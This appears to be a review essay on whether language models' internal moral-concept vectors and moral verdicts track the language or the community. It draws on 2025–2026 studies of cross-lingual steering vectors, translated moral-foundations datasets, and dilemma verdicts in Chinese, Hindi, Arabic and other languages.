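Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extracted vectors from newer models with eight or nine billion parameters. They covered 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, including honesty and deception. They had two language models write more than two million short stories in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. Each pair of stories had the same setting and characters but illustrated opposite concepts.

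For each concept, researchers made a vector from the stories in four languages and used it to score stories in the fifth. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random story illustrating the concept scores higher than a random story illustrating its opposite. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The median AUROC was at least 0.997 in each of the three models tested. The four-language vector also had a median cosine similarity of about 0.95 with a vector made from the fifth language alone.

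This agreement is much stronger than one would expect from an English-heavy model like LLaMA2, but all five languages have plenty of text online. The result doesn't show that agreement would be as strong for Swahili or Chichewa.

High accuracy also doesn't show that two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Vectors made from only eight stories on each side ranked new stories well (a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93), but two vectors made from different sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. A vector made from English stories can therefore work on Chinese stories without being nearly the same as the Chinese vector.

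All six pairs in the category of honour, shame and saving face were among the slowest third to settle on a stable direction as the researchers added stories. This may be due to how the models wrote the stories rather than to cultural differences. Vectors generally settled more slowly when the opposing stories used similar words, and "truthfulness" against "lying" was among the slowest pairs of all.

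Transfer can also start from Chinese. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made vectors for twelve values that the Chinese government promotes, such as harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. A language model wrote dilemmas in Chinese on topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and reviewers kept those they considered realistic and culturally appropriate. The researchers then had these translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

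Adding the Chinese vectors to a model's internal activity as it answered, a technique called steering, raised its agreement with the favoured options in all five other languages. However, the rejected option in each dilemma put short-term or personal gain first, so the vectors for patriotism and integrity may both partly represent unselfishness. That would help them work in every language.

### One language can change another

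Similar vectors may also mean that a model has blended two communities' concepts. For *Double Trouble* (2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained 40 small models on English alone or on English and one of eight other languages. They aligned the models using 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 contrasts, such as individual versus collective. Their opening example is "wedding dress", which a model might place nearer to red or to white depending on the other language in its training data.

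In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed more from English-only models than English-only models with different random starting points differed from one another. The differences remained when both kinds of model were trained on the same amount of English. Values and norms were only one of the ten groups of concepts tested, so the average result doesn't show how much the models differed on a word such as "fair".

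The differences were largest in the middle layers, where Xu and colleagues also found the most similar vectors across languages. These findings are compatible because, if a model uses the same middle layers for English and Chinese, learning Chinese could change its English concepts there. A cosine similarity of 0.95 between its English and Chinese vectors might then reflect how much the model shares between languages, even if its users disagree about what is unfair.

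### Moral foundations inside a model

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied how value concepts relate to one another within English. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers the five concerns of moral foundations theory in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers made the vectors from short scenarios and checked them against Reddit posts that people had labelled. The five concerns had separable directions, and steering along them changed the models' moral answers in predictable ways.

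Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for pluralism over the theory that all moral judgment rests on harm. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, for some of the vectors, they subtracted the average activity for the other moral concerns, which removes whatever all the concerns have in common. If every scenario involved perceived harm, the subtraction would remove much of what represents it.

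Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared moral sentences with neutral ones instead, so anything the moral foundations share could remain in their directions. The directions for six foundations, including liberty, had an average cosine similarity of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The six directions were distinct but had something in common. That could be harm, a more general idea of morality, or emotional intensity, which the study did not rule out.

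Moral foundations theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this, but the test was too weak to count much against the theory. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

The relations among vectors may be more useful for translation than the vectors themselves. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that compatible values in Shalom Schwartz's theory have similar vectors, while conflicting values have dissimilar or opposed ones. Researchers could make the same comparison separately in English and Chinese. Judging by the acts people list, the vector for "bu daode" should be closer to the one for "bu wenming" than the vector for "immoral" is to the one for "uncultured". If the two English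 vectors were just as close, they would not reflect a difference that is clear in people's lists.

### Fifty thousand posts in Polish

*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) tested whether moral content survives translation. Skórski used Claude Sonnet to translate 51,744 English Reddit and Twitter posts into Polish. Trained annotators had already labelled the English posts for the five moral foundations.

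LaBSE, a program that turns sentences in different languages into comparable lists of numbers, measured how close each translation was to its original. The average cosine similarity was 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. Some translations changed the tone, such as one in which "sleeping with her" became much coarser in Polish.

Skórski then trained simple classifiers to predict the labels from the LaBSE numbers, separately for each language. The table gives their AUROC.

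| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

Translation typically reduced accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.02, though the gap reached 0.047 for authority in one collection of tweets. This is good evidence that a program can recover the English annotators' categories from Polish text.

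Skórski attributes the larger gap for authority to a real cultural difference in how Polish speakers express it. The experiment can't show this, because the Polish texts were translations of English posts and no Polish speaker had labelled them. He acknowledges that he can't measure such differences with labels carried over from the English posts, and proposes that native speakers relabel a sample.

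### The problem with carried-over labels

Skórski and Xu et al. both translated English examples and kept the English labels. They tested whether an English concept survives translation, not whether speakers of the other language have the same concept.

Suppose researchers label killing as immoral and spitting in the street as not immoral, then translate both descriptions into Chinese. A vector made from such examples will score killing higher and do well on any test with the same labels. But the Beijing students described earlier were more likely to apply "bu daode" to spitting than to killing. A model that had learned their usage perfectly would score spitting higher, which would count as an error on the test.

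Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their translations overlook cultural differences. They suggest that when an English vector fails in another language, the failure may reveal a difference in values. That would be a good use of the method if native speakers supplied the labels. With translated labels, the failure could equally come from a bad translation or too little training text.

Writing new examples in each language does not solve the problem by itself. Scherbakov and colleagues didn't translate their stories, but they used one short description to define each pair of concepts in all five languages. A Mandarin story about honour therefore illustrated the researchers' idea of honour. The Chinese dilemmas have the same problem in reverse, because their Chinese labels are carried into English. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also used translated questionnaires to test value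 vectors in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

Keeping the original labels when translating a dataset may do little harm if the communities are similar. Four French annotators checked 500 norms and the matching moral and immoral actions from *Histoires Morales* (2025), a French translation of English stories about everyday morality. The norms fit French views in 98 per cent of cases. Most annotators disagreed with the original label for 1 per cent of the moral actions and 4.2 per cent of the immoral ones, and they split evenly on another 7.2 per cent of the immoral ones.

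These figures are reassuring for French but probably too optimistic, because an item counted as suitable even if one of the four annotators objected. The annotators also judged acts that English speakers had chosen, so they could reject a label but not add a wrong that the English stories had left out. Western and Beijing students used "immoral" and "bu daode" so differently that English labels could be wrong far more often in a Chinese version.

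### An experiment with native labels

In a better experiment, people in Vancouver and Beijing would first describe several hundred acts from their own lives. Translators and reviewers would prepare every description in both languages. New participants in each city would then say whether their own word, "immoral" or "bu daode", applied to each act and, separately, whether the act was wrong.

The researchers would use the Chinese descriptions to make one vector with the Vancouver labels and another with the Beijing labels, then compare how well each predicts Beijing's verdicts on new acts. The acts on which the cities disagree matter most, since both vectors should do well on the rest. A vector made with randomly shuffled labels would show how much of their accuracy is due to chance. This control is needed because the classifiers can fit almost any labels when there are few examples. Reblitz-Richardson's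 classifiers had 2,049 parameters each and only 64 training texts.

If the Beijing vector predicts better, the model's activity contains the information needed to classify acts as the Beijing participants do. The model might still not use that information when it processes the word "bu daode". To test this, the researchers could make another vector from texts by Beijing writers, comparing passages that call an act "bu daode" with similar passages that don't. They would hide the word itself so that the vector could not simply detect it. If this vector ranked the acts as the Beijing participants did, the model would have learned local usage, whereas a ranking like the Vancouver participants' would mean it had attached a Chinese word to an English concept.

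The comparison also needs enough examples. Scherbakov and colleagues needed about 128 stories on each side to get a similarity above 0.9 between independent vectors for the same concept. With the 26 acts from the earlier survey, two vectors could look very different by chance. Style also matters, since changing which model wrote the stories lowered the similarity to about 0.87, a larger drop than changing the language caused. Researchers should therefore use similar kinds of text and compare the difference between Vancouver and Beijing with the difference between two random halves of the Beijing examples.

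No published study appears to have run this experiment as of December 2026, although several have collected useful material:

- *MFTCXplain* (2025) contains 3,000 tweets from hate speech collections in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Annotators labelled them for moral foundations using a shared coding guide.
- *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) uses 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. A separate team labelled each language, but all the teams followed the same guidelines.
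- *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) collected people's choices between actions in moral scenarios, along with their answers to value questionnaires, in several languages.

Labels from native speakers are an improvement, but the speakers still follow a shared guide to what counts as fairness or loyalty. In the nine-language collection, agreement between annotators averaged only 0.486, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This low agreement also limits how well any vector could predict their labels. A person's choice between two actions doesn't show which value word they would apply to either one.

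*One Model, Many Morals* (2025), the closest existing test, compares the verdicts of 13 models with judgments from speakers of six languages. It does not test whether the concept vectors inside the models follow each community's use of its own words.

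## Do a model's moral judgments follow the language or the community?

A language model given the same dilemma in two languages sometimes condemns an act in one and excuses it in the other. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, give the example of wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. It may have learned how Chinese speakers judge such parents, but a verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. Chinese speakers also belong to different communities, and students in Hong Kong and Beijing apply the same Chinese word for "immoral" to different acts.

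### Three explanations for a changed verdict

The model may have learned a local concept and apply the Hindi word for "unfair" to what Hindi speakers count as unfair. It may instead be worse at Hindi and misread the dilemma or the instructions. Or the case may be so close that any small rewording can change the verdict.

| Test | Local concept | Weaker command | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with local speakers where communities differ | High | Near chance | Near chance |
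| Applying a principle that the user states | As good as in English | Worse than in English | Varies between attempts |
| Rewording the dilemma in the same language | Verdict stays | Verdict mostly stays | Verdict often changes |
| Using a more capable model | Difference remains | Difference shrinks | Hard to predict |

Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024) included two of these checks in an early study, *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*. They gave four dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 and first asked for a verdict without guidance, running each of the six possible orders of the three answers five times. They then told the models which principle to follow, such as putting loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality. The models applied the stated principles best in English and Russian and worst in Hindi and Swahili.

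If a model can't apply a principle that the user has just stated in Hindi, the verdicts it gives in Hindi without such guidance are poor evidence about Hindi speakers' values. Agarwal and colleagues still suspected that the models' values were biased, because the failures depended on the dilemma. GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three models, as we would expect if weaker command of the language caused much of the problem.

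### Judgments from speakers of six languages

To test whether a model follows a local concept, researchers need judgments from local people. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025, since revised), Farid and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of the four datasets came with English speakers' judgments and one with Chinese speakers' judgments, and the researchers translated these three datasets into the other languages. For the fourth, UniMoral, speakers of each language had chosen between two actions in each of 194 dilemmas. The table shows how well the models matched the majority choice, on a weighted F-measure from 0 to 1.

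| Language | Average of 13 models | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

The Hindi average combines two very different sets of scores. Two Llama models scored 0.79 and 0.70, and the other eleven scored between 0.13 and 0.35. If both answers are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5 and always giving the same answer scores about 0.33. Most of the models therefore did worse in Hindi than random guessing, which suggests that they failed at the task, so their scores are little evidence of whose values they hold.

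General ignorance of Hindi does not explain these failures either, because Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 on a Hindi test about justice, but 0.34 on the Hindi version of UniMoral and 0.13 on a Hindi test about duties. Each test had its own instructions in each language, so particular instructions or answer formats may have lowered some models' scores. In an example that the paper prints in full, the Hindi run produced no usable verdict.

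The same example shows what a misreading can look like. Someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. The model accepted this excuse in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it called the decision unreasonable, explaining that the trainer could no longer train effectively and there was no point in continuing with her. Those are reasons to stop, so the explanation contradicts the verdict, and the answer can be accounted for without a theory of Arab ethics.

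If models learned Chinese speakers' standards along with the language, they should predict Chinese speakers' judgments best when they answer in Chinese. On the dataset of Chinese judgments, they averaged 0.46 in Chinese and slightly over 0.5 in English and Russian. All three figures are close to chance, so they are weak evidence, but they don't support the local-concept explanation.

Farid and colleagues describe UniMoral's scenarios as native to each language, and conclude that translation cannot be the main cause of the English advantage. But *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, by Shivani Kumar and David Jurgens, who built the dataset and also worked on the newer study, describes a different origin. A language model wrote 144 of the 194 scenarios, in English and based on classic psychological dilemmas, and the other 50 came from Reddit. A translation program then put them into the other five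 languages and people checked the results, so in those languages only the judgments are native.

Even so, the human answers differed by language. Chinese speakers gave politeness more weight in their decisions, which fits earlier evidence that the Chinese word for "immoral" is closely tied to incivility. Hindi and Arabic speakers gave more weight to sacred values. A dataset of dilemmas written in Beijing or Delhi might show larger differences.

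*MET* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark, MCLASH, because direct translation fails to adapt culture-specific items. The paper also has models choose moral considerations that suit the culture and then reason in the user's language. It reports that the most helpful considerations differed between cultures.

### Similar reasons for different verdicts

A model that uses a community's own moral concepts should also give the kinds of reasons that community gives. To check this, Farid and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to sort Qwen3.5-27B's explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, was the most common theory in five of the six languages, with 38 to 56 per cent of explanations. In Hindi, duty-based ethics was most common, with 38 per cent. The reasoning steps were also very similar in all six languages. An expert who checked 40 of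 the explanations mostly agreed with the sorting.

The researchers conclude that the language changes a model's verdicts but does not make its moral reasoning specific to the community that speaks it. Their instructions probably made the reasoning more similar across languages, though. In several prompts they named the theory to apply, and in one Hindi prompt they told the model it was an expert in utilitarian ethics. The reasons a model gives also may not be what produced its verdict.

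Farid and colleagues measured the moral content of each explanation with the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of English words. Each word has five probabilities, one per moral foundation, for how strongly it signals that foundation. They averaged these probabilities over each sentence. For the other languages, they machine-translated the words, translated them back, and asked native speakers to check doubtful cases.

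This method has the same weakness as labels carried over from English, because the translation of "fair" inherits the English word's score. A word with no English counterpart has no score, so an explanation that condemned somebody in purely local terms would seem to have little moral content. Hindi explanations had consistently weak moral signals, which could be due to the explanations themselves or to gaps in the dictionary.

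Back-translation can't settle this question because it tests only words that were on the English list to begin with. The original and back-translated words were most similar for Hindi (0.81) and least similar for Arabic (0.68). Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues (2018) used a better check in *Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*. They asked Japanese participants to describe situations that respect or violate each foundation, then tested whether the Japanese dictionary sorted these descriptions correctly. It did, although participants' questionnaire scores matched the content of their descriptions only for harm and fairness.

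The evidence that models ignore local values is also weaker than it looks. Farid and colleagues tested whether UniMoral participants' scores on the revised moral foundations questionnaire predicted which action a model chose. Care scores did not predict the choice in any of the six languages, and no foundation's scores did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. But the two actions in each dilemma are listed in no particular moral order. If the first action is the caring one in half the dilemmas and the callous one in the other half, even a model guided entirely by care will show no overall link between care and choosing the first action.

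Finally, the researchers searched for the models' phrases in training text. They could do this only for OLMo-2, a model trained mostly on English, because its training data are public. About 3 per cent of its output matched the training text word for word. When it answered in Chinese, about 89 per cent of the matching web pages were in Chinese, but the page with the most matches came from an essay-writing service and discussed executives' self-interest. A model can evidently learn from Chinese pages without learning how a Chinese community makes moral judgments.

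### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

When a user writes in Chinese and the model also reasons in Chinese, a changed verdict could come from the language of the dilemma or the language of the reasoning. Li and colleagues separated the two by testing all four combinations of English and Chinese. They used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from the same Chinese collection that Farid and colleagues used. Nine models completed all four combinations.

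Changing the language the models reasoned in shifted the share of people they blamed about twice as much as changing the language of the dilemma. The table also shows the share of individual verdicts that changed, averaged over the nine models.

| What changed | Measure | Reddit posts | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning language | Shift in share blamed | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Dilemma language | Shift in share blamed | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
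| Reasoning language | Verdicts that changed | 17.8% | 13.1% |
| Dilemma language | Verdicts that changed | 18.3% | 16.1% |

By the second measure, the share of verdicts that change, the dilemma's language matters at least as much as the reasoning language. The two measures differ because changes in opposite directions cancel out when only the share blamed is counted. Among the verdicts on Reddit posts that changed with the reasoning language, 68 per cent went from blame in English to no blame in Chinese, and 32 per cent went the other way. Since 19 per cent of verdicts changed in that analysis, the share blamed was about 7 points lower in Chinese (0.19 × (0.68 − 0.32)). The verdicts that changed with the dilemma's language were split more evenly between the two directions.

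The exact ratio is doubtful because the paper's table of blame rates for each model implies shifts of about 11 and 7 points on the Reddit posts, not 7.2 and 3.5. But the reasoning language also had the larger effect when the researchers repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate, at 7.8 points against 3.4.

Li and colleagues then asked whether the models' priorities had changed or only their severity. They fitted an equation for each model in each condition:

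log-odds of blame = severity + Σ weight × foundation score

The foundation scores measure how much considerations such as loyalty or equality guide the person telling the story, and the weights measure how the model responds to each one. Switching language mostly changed the severity term. The ranking of the weights stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.88. This suggests that a model reasoning in Chinese has similar priorities but judges more leniently. However, the equation can detect a change of priorities only among the foundations it includes, and the scores came from other language models.

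Greater leniency did not bring the models closer to Chinese judgments. The people who labelled the Chinese dilemmas found fault in half of them. Given the dilemmas in Chinese, the nine models found fault in about 33 per cent when they reasoned in English and 30 per cent when they reasoned in Chinese. This comparison is rough, because the researchers selected and rewrote the dilemmas, and matching totals would not prove agreement on individual cases. Still, a model that had acquired the local concept should not move away from local judgments.

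Two other causes could explain the leniency. The system prompt said "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", so the models may have been playing a role as well as changing language. In a small test with 30 stories and three models, an instruction to answer in Chinese but keep English moral standards removed only 12 to 33 per cent of the changed verdicts. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, counted in characters. Chinese needs fewer characters than English to say the same thing, but the models may also have reasoned less.

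### Two kinds of authority

Before the main analysis, the authority foundation showed very different patterns in the two sets of dilemmas. Li and colleagues read the cases and traced this to the label "authority", which covered different things in each set. The Reddit posts mostly concern parents, siblings and in-laws, while the Chinese dilemmas mostly concern employers, civic rules and professional duties.

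Suppose a model blames people who defy an employer but excuses people who defy a parent. Its weight for authority will then have opposite signs in the Chinese dilemmas and the Reddit posts. A researcher could easily conclude that the model respects authority more in a Chinese setting, even though it applies the same standards to both.

The researchers therefore split authority into family and institutional authority, following the Confucian distinction between "xiao" (filial piety) and "zhong" (loyalty to institutions). GPT-OSS was more forgiving when the storyteller appealed to family authority, while most other models were less forgiving.

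The researchers had mistakenly treated "authority" in the two datasets as the same concept, when the label was broader than what either dataset mostly contained. They noticed because the datasets differed far more on authority than on the other foundations. With only one dataset, they would have had no sign of the problem.

The split improved the equation's predictions very little. The chance of correctly ranking a blamed person above an excused one rose from 0.764 to 0.768 in English and from 0.778 to 0.782 in Chinese. The split also doesn't show that Chinese speakers have two concepts where English speakers have one, because the difference was in the topics of the dilemmas. Researchers would also need Chinese family quarrels and American office disputes to test whether the concepts differ.

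### Which culture does the model assume?

Some of the reasoning that Li and colleagues quote appeals to local norms. In one Reddit post, a woman objects to her sister and brother-in-law showering together while staying with her. A model reasoning in English blamed her for imposing a needless rule on guests under great stress. When it reasoned in Chinese about the Chinese version, it excused her and mentioned awkwardness in Chinese family culture, although nothing in the post suggests that the family is Chinese. Li and colleagues picked such cases because both the verdict and the moral considerations had changed, so the cases show that this can happen, but not how often.

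In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) found the same tendency in ordinary advice. They wrote 20 questions without cultural references, on topics such as health and business, and put them to five small or medium-sized models in six languages. They translated all the answers into English, and another model could usually tell from the content which culture matched the language of the question. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also of lower quality than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

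Local references in a model's answer don't show that it has the local concept. A model can mention Chinese families because it has linked the language with a stereotype, and still misjudge which acts a family in Shenyang would condemn. Quality was also lower in three of the languages, so the effects of cultural context are hard to separate from those of weaker command of the language.

Jain and Chopra also checked for instability. They gave one model a quiz about the customs of different countries, translated into several languages, and then added random strings of characters to the questions. The score varied significantly between languages but hardly at all between random strings, so the effect of language was more than noise, at least for factual questions. The model's answers to moral dilemmas that divide people may be less stable.

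### Tests of stronger models

Variation in a model's moral judgments across languages can be a sign of poor quality. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from the same stories in different languages. Nearly all the models gave more similar morals across languages than people did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals. Two smaller models' morals varied more than people's, but also matched people's less well. A researcher who measured only variation would have rated these two models the most sensitive to culture.

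Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested one version of the local-concept explanation on six frontier models. People who live with corrupt officials may judge a bribe or an unpaid tax less harshly, and a model may learn this attitude from their language. The models rated the acceptability of acts from 1 to 5 in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. In the first study, which named the institutional problem openly, none of the predictions held.

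The second study compared open descriptions with vaguer ones. Ratings of the vaguer cases differed more between languages than ratings of private matters such as deceiving a friend. The main prediction was that they would also differ more than ratings of the open cases, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Differences between languages also did not significantly track differences in the quality of institutions (a correlation of 0.16). The link appeared when Powdthavee left out Chinese, a decision made after seeing the data.

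Powdthavee suggests that safety training makes models respond to words such as "bribe" the same way in every language, which would hide whatever they had learned from local text. That is possible, but the differences were small even in the vaguer cases. The standard deviation of the nine languages' average ratings never exceeded 0.35 on the five-point scale. The paper also cites Haslett and colleagues, who found that frontier models, even Chinese-made ones, were closer to Western populations than to Chinese populations when answering in Mandarin.

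No published test appears to cover the flagship models of late 2026. Li and colleagues compared nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025. Farid and colleagues used only open-weight models.

### How far the data decide

The best explanation for the lowest scores in Hindi and Arabic is that the models have a weaker command of those languages, including trouble following instructions in them. This explanation fits the Chinese results less well, because the models in that experiment mostly handle Chinese competently.

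Instability probably accounts for many of the changed verdicts in Chinese. On the Reddit posts, changing either language alone altered about 18 per cent of verdicts. If the two changes had acted independently, making both would have altered about 30 per cent, allowing for verdicts that changed and changed back. Changing both actually altered about 21 per cent, which suggests that many of the same borderline dilemmas were sensitive to both. Li and colleagues ran each dilemma only once per condition and did not report how often an English paraphrase changes a verdict, so it is unclear how much of the 18 per cent is due to language. But instability alone would not produce the consistent shift towards leniency.

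The local-concept explanation has the least support so far, but hardly anyone has tested it directly. UniMoral would allow a better test because its dilemmas are the same in all six languages. Researchers could select the dilemmas on which Arabic and English speakers chose different actions. A model with local concepts should choose the Arabic speakers' action in Arabic and the English speakers' action in English, while a model with a single set of standards should choose the same action in both languages.

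Three people per dilemma are too few to show whether two communities disagree. Suppose that 60 per cent of each community prefers the same action. The majority in a random sample of three will favour the other action 35 per cent of the time, so the two samples' majorities will differ on about 46 per cent of such dilemmas even though the communities agree. With 51 people per dilemma, they will differ on about 14 per cent.

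With more people, researchers could also compare the share who choose each answer, instead of only the majority's choice. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, larger models match people's average preferences in dilemmas about self-driving cars, but they nearly always make the same choice where people are divided. A model that always gives the answer 60 per cent of a community prefers would score perfectly when compared with the majority, but would misrepresent the other 40 per cent.
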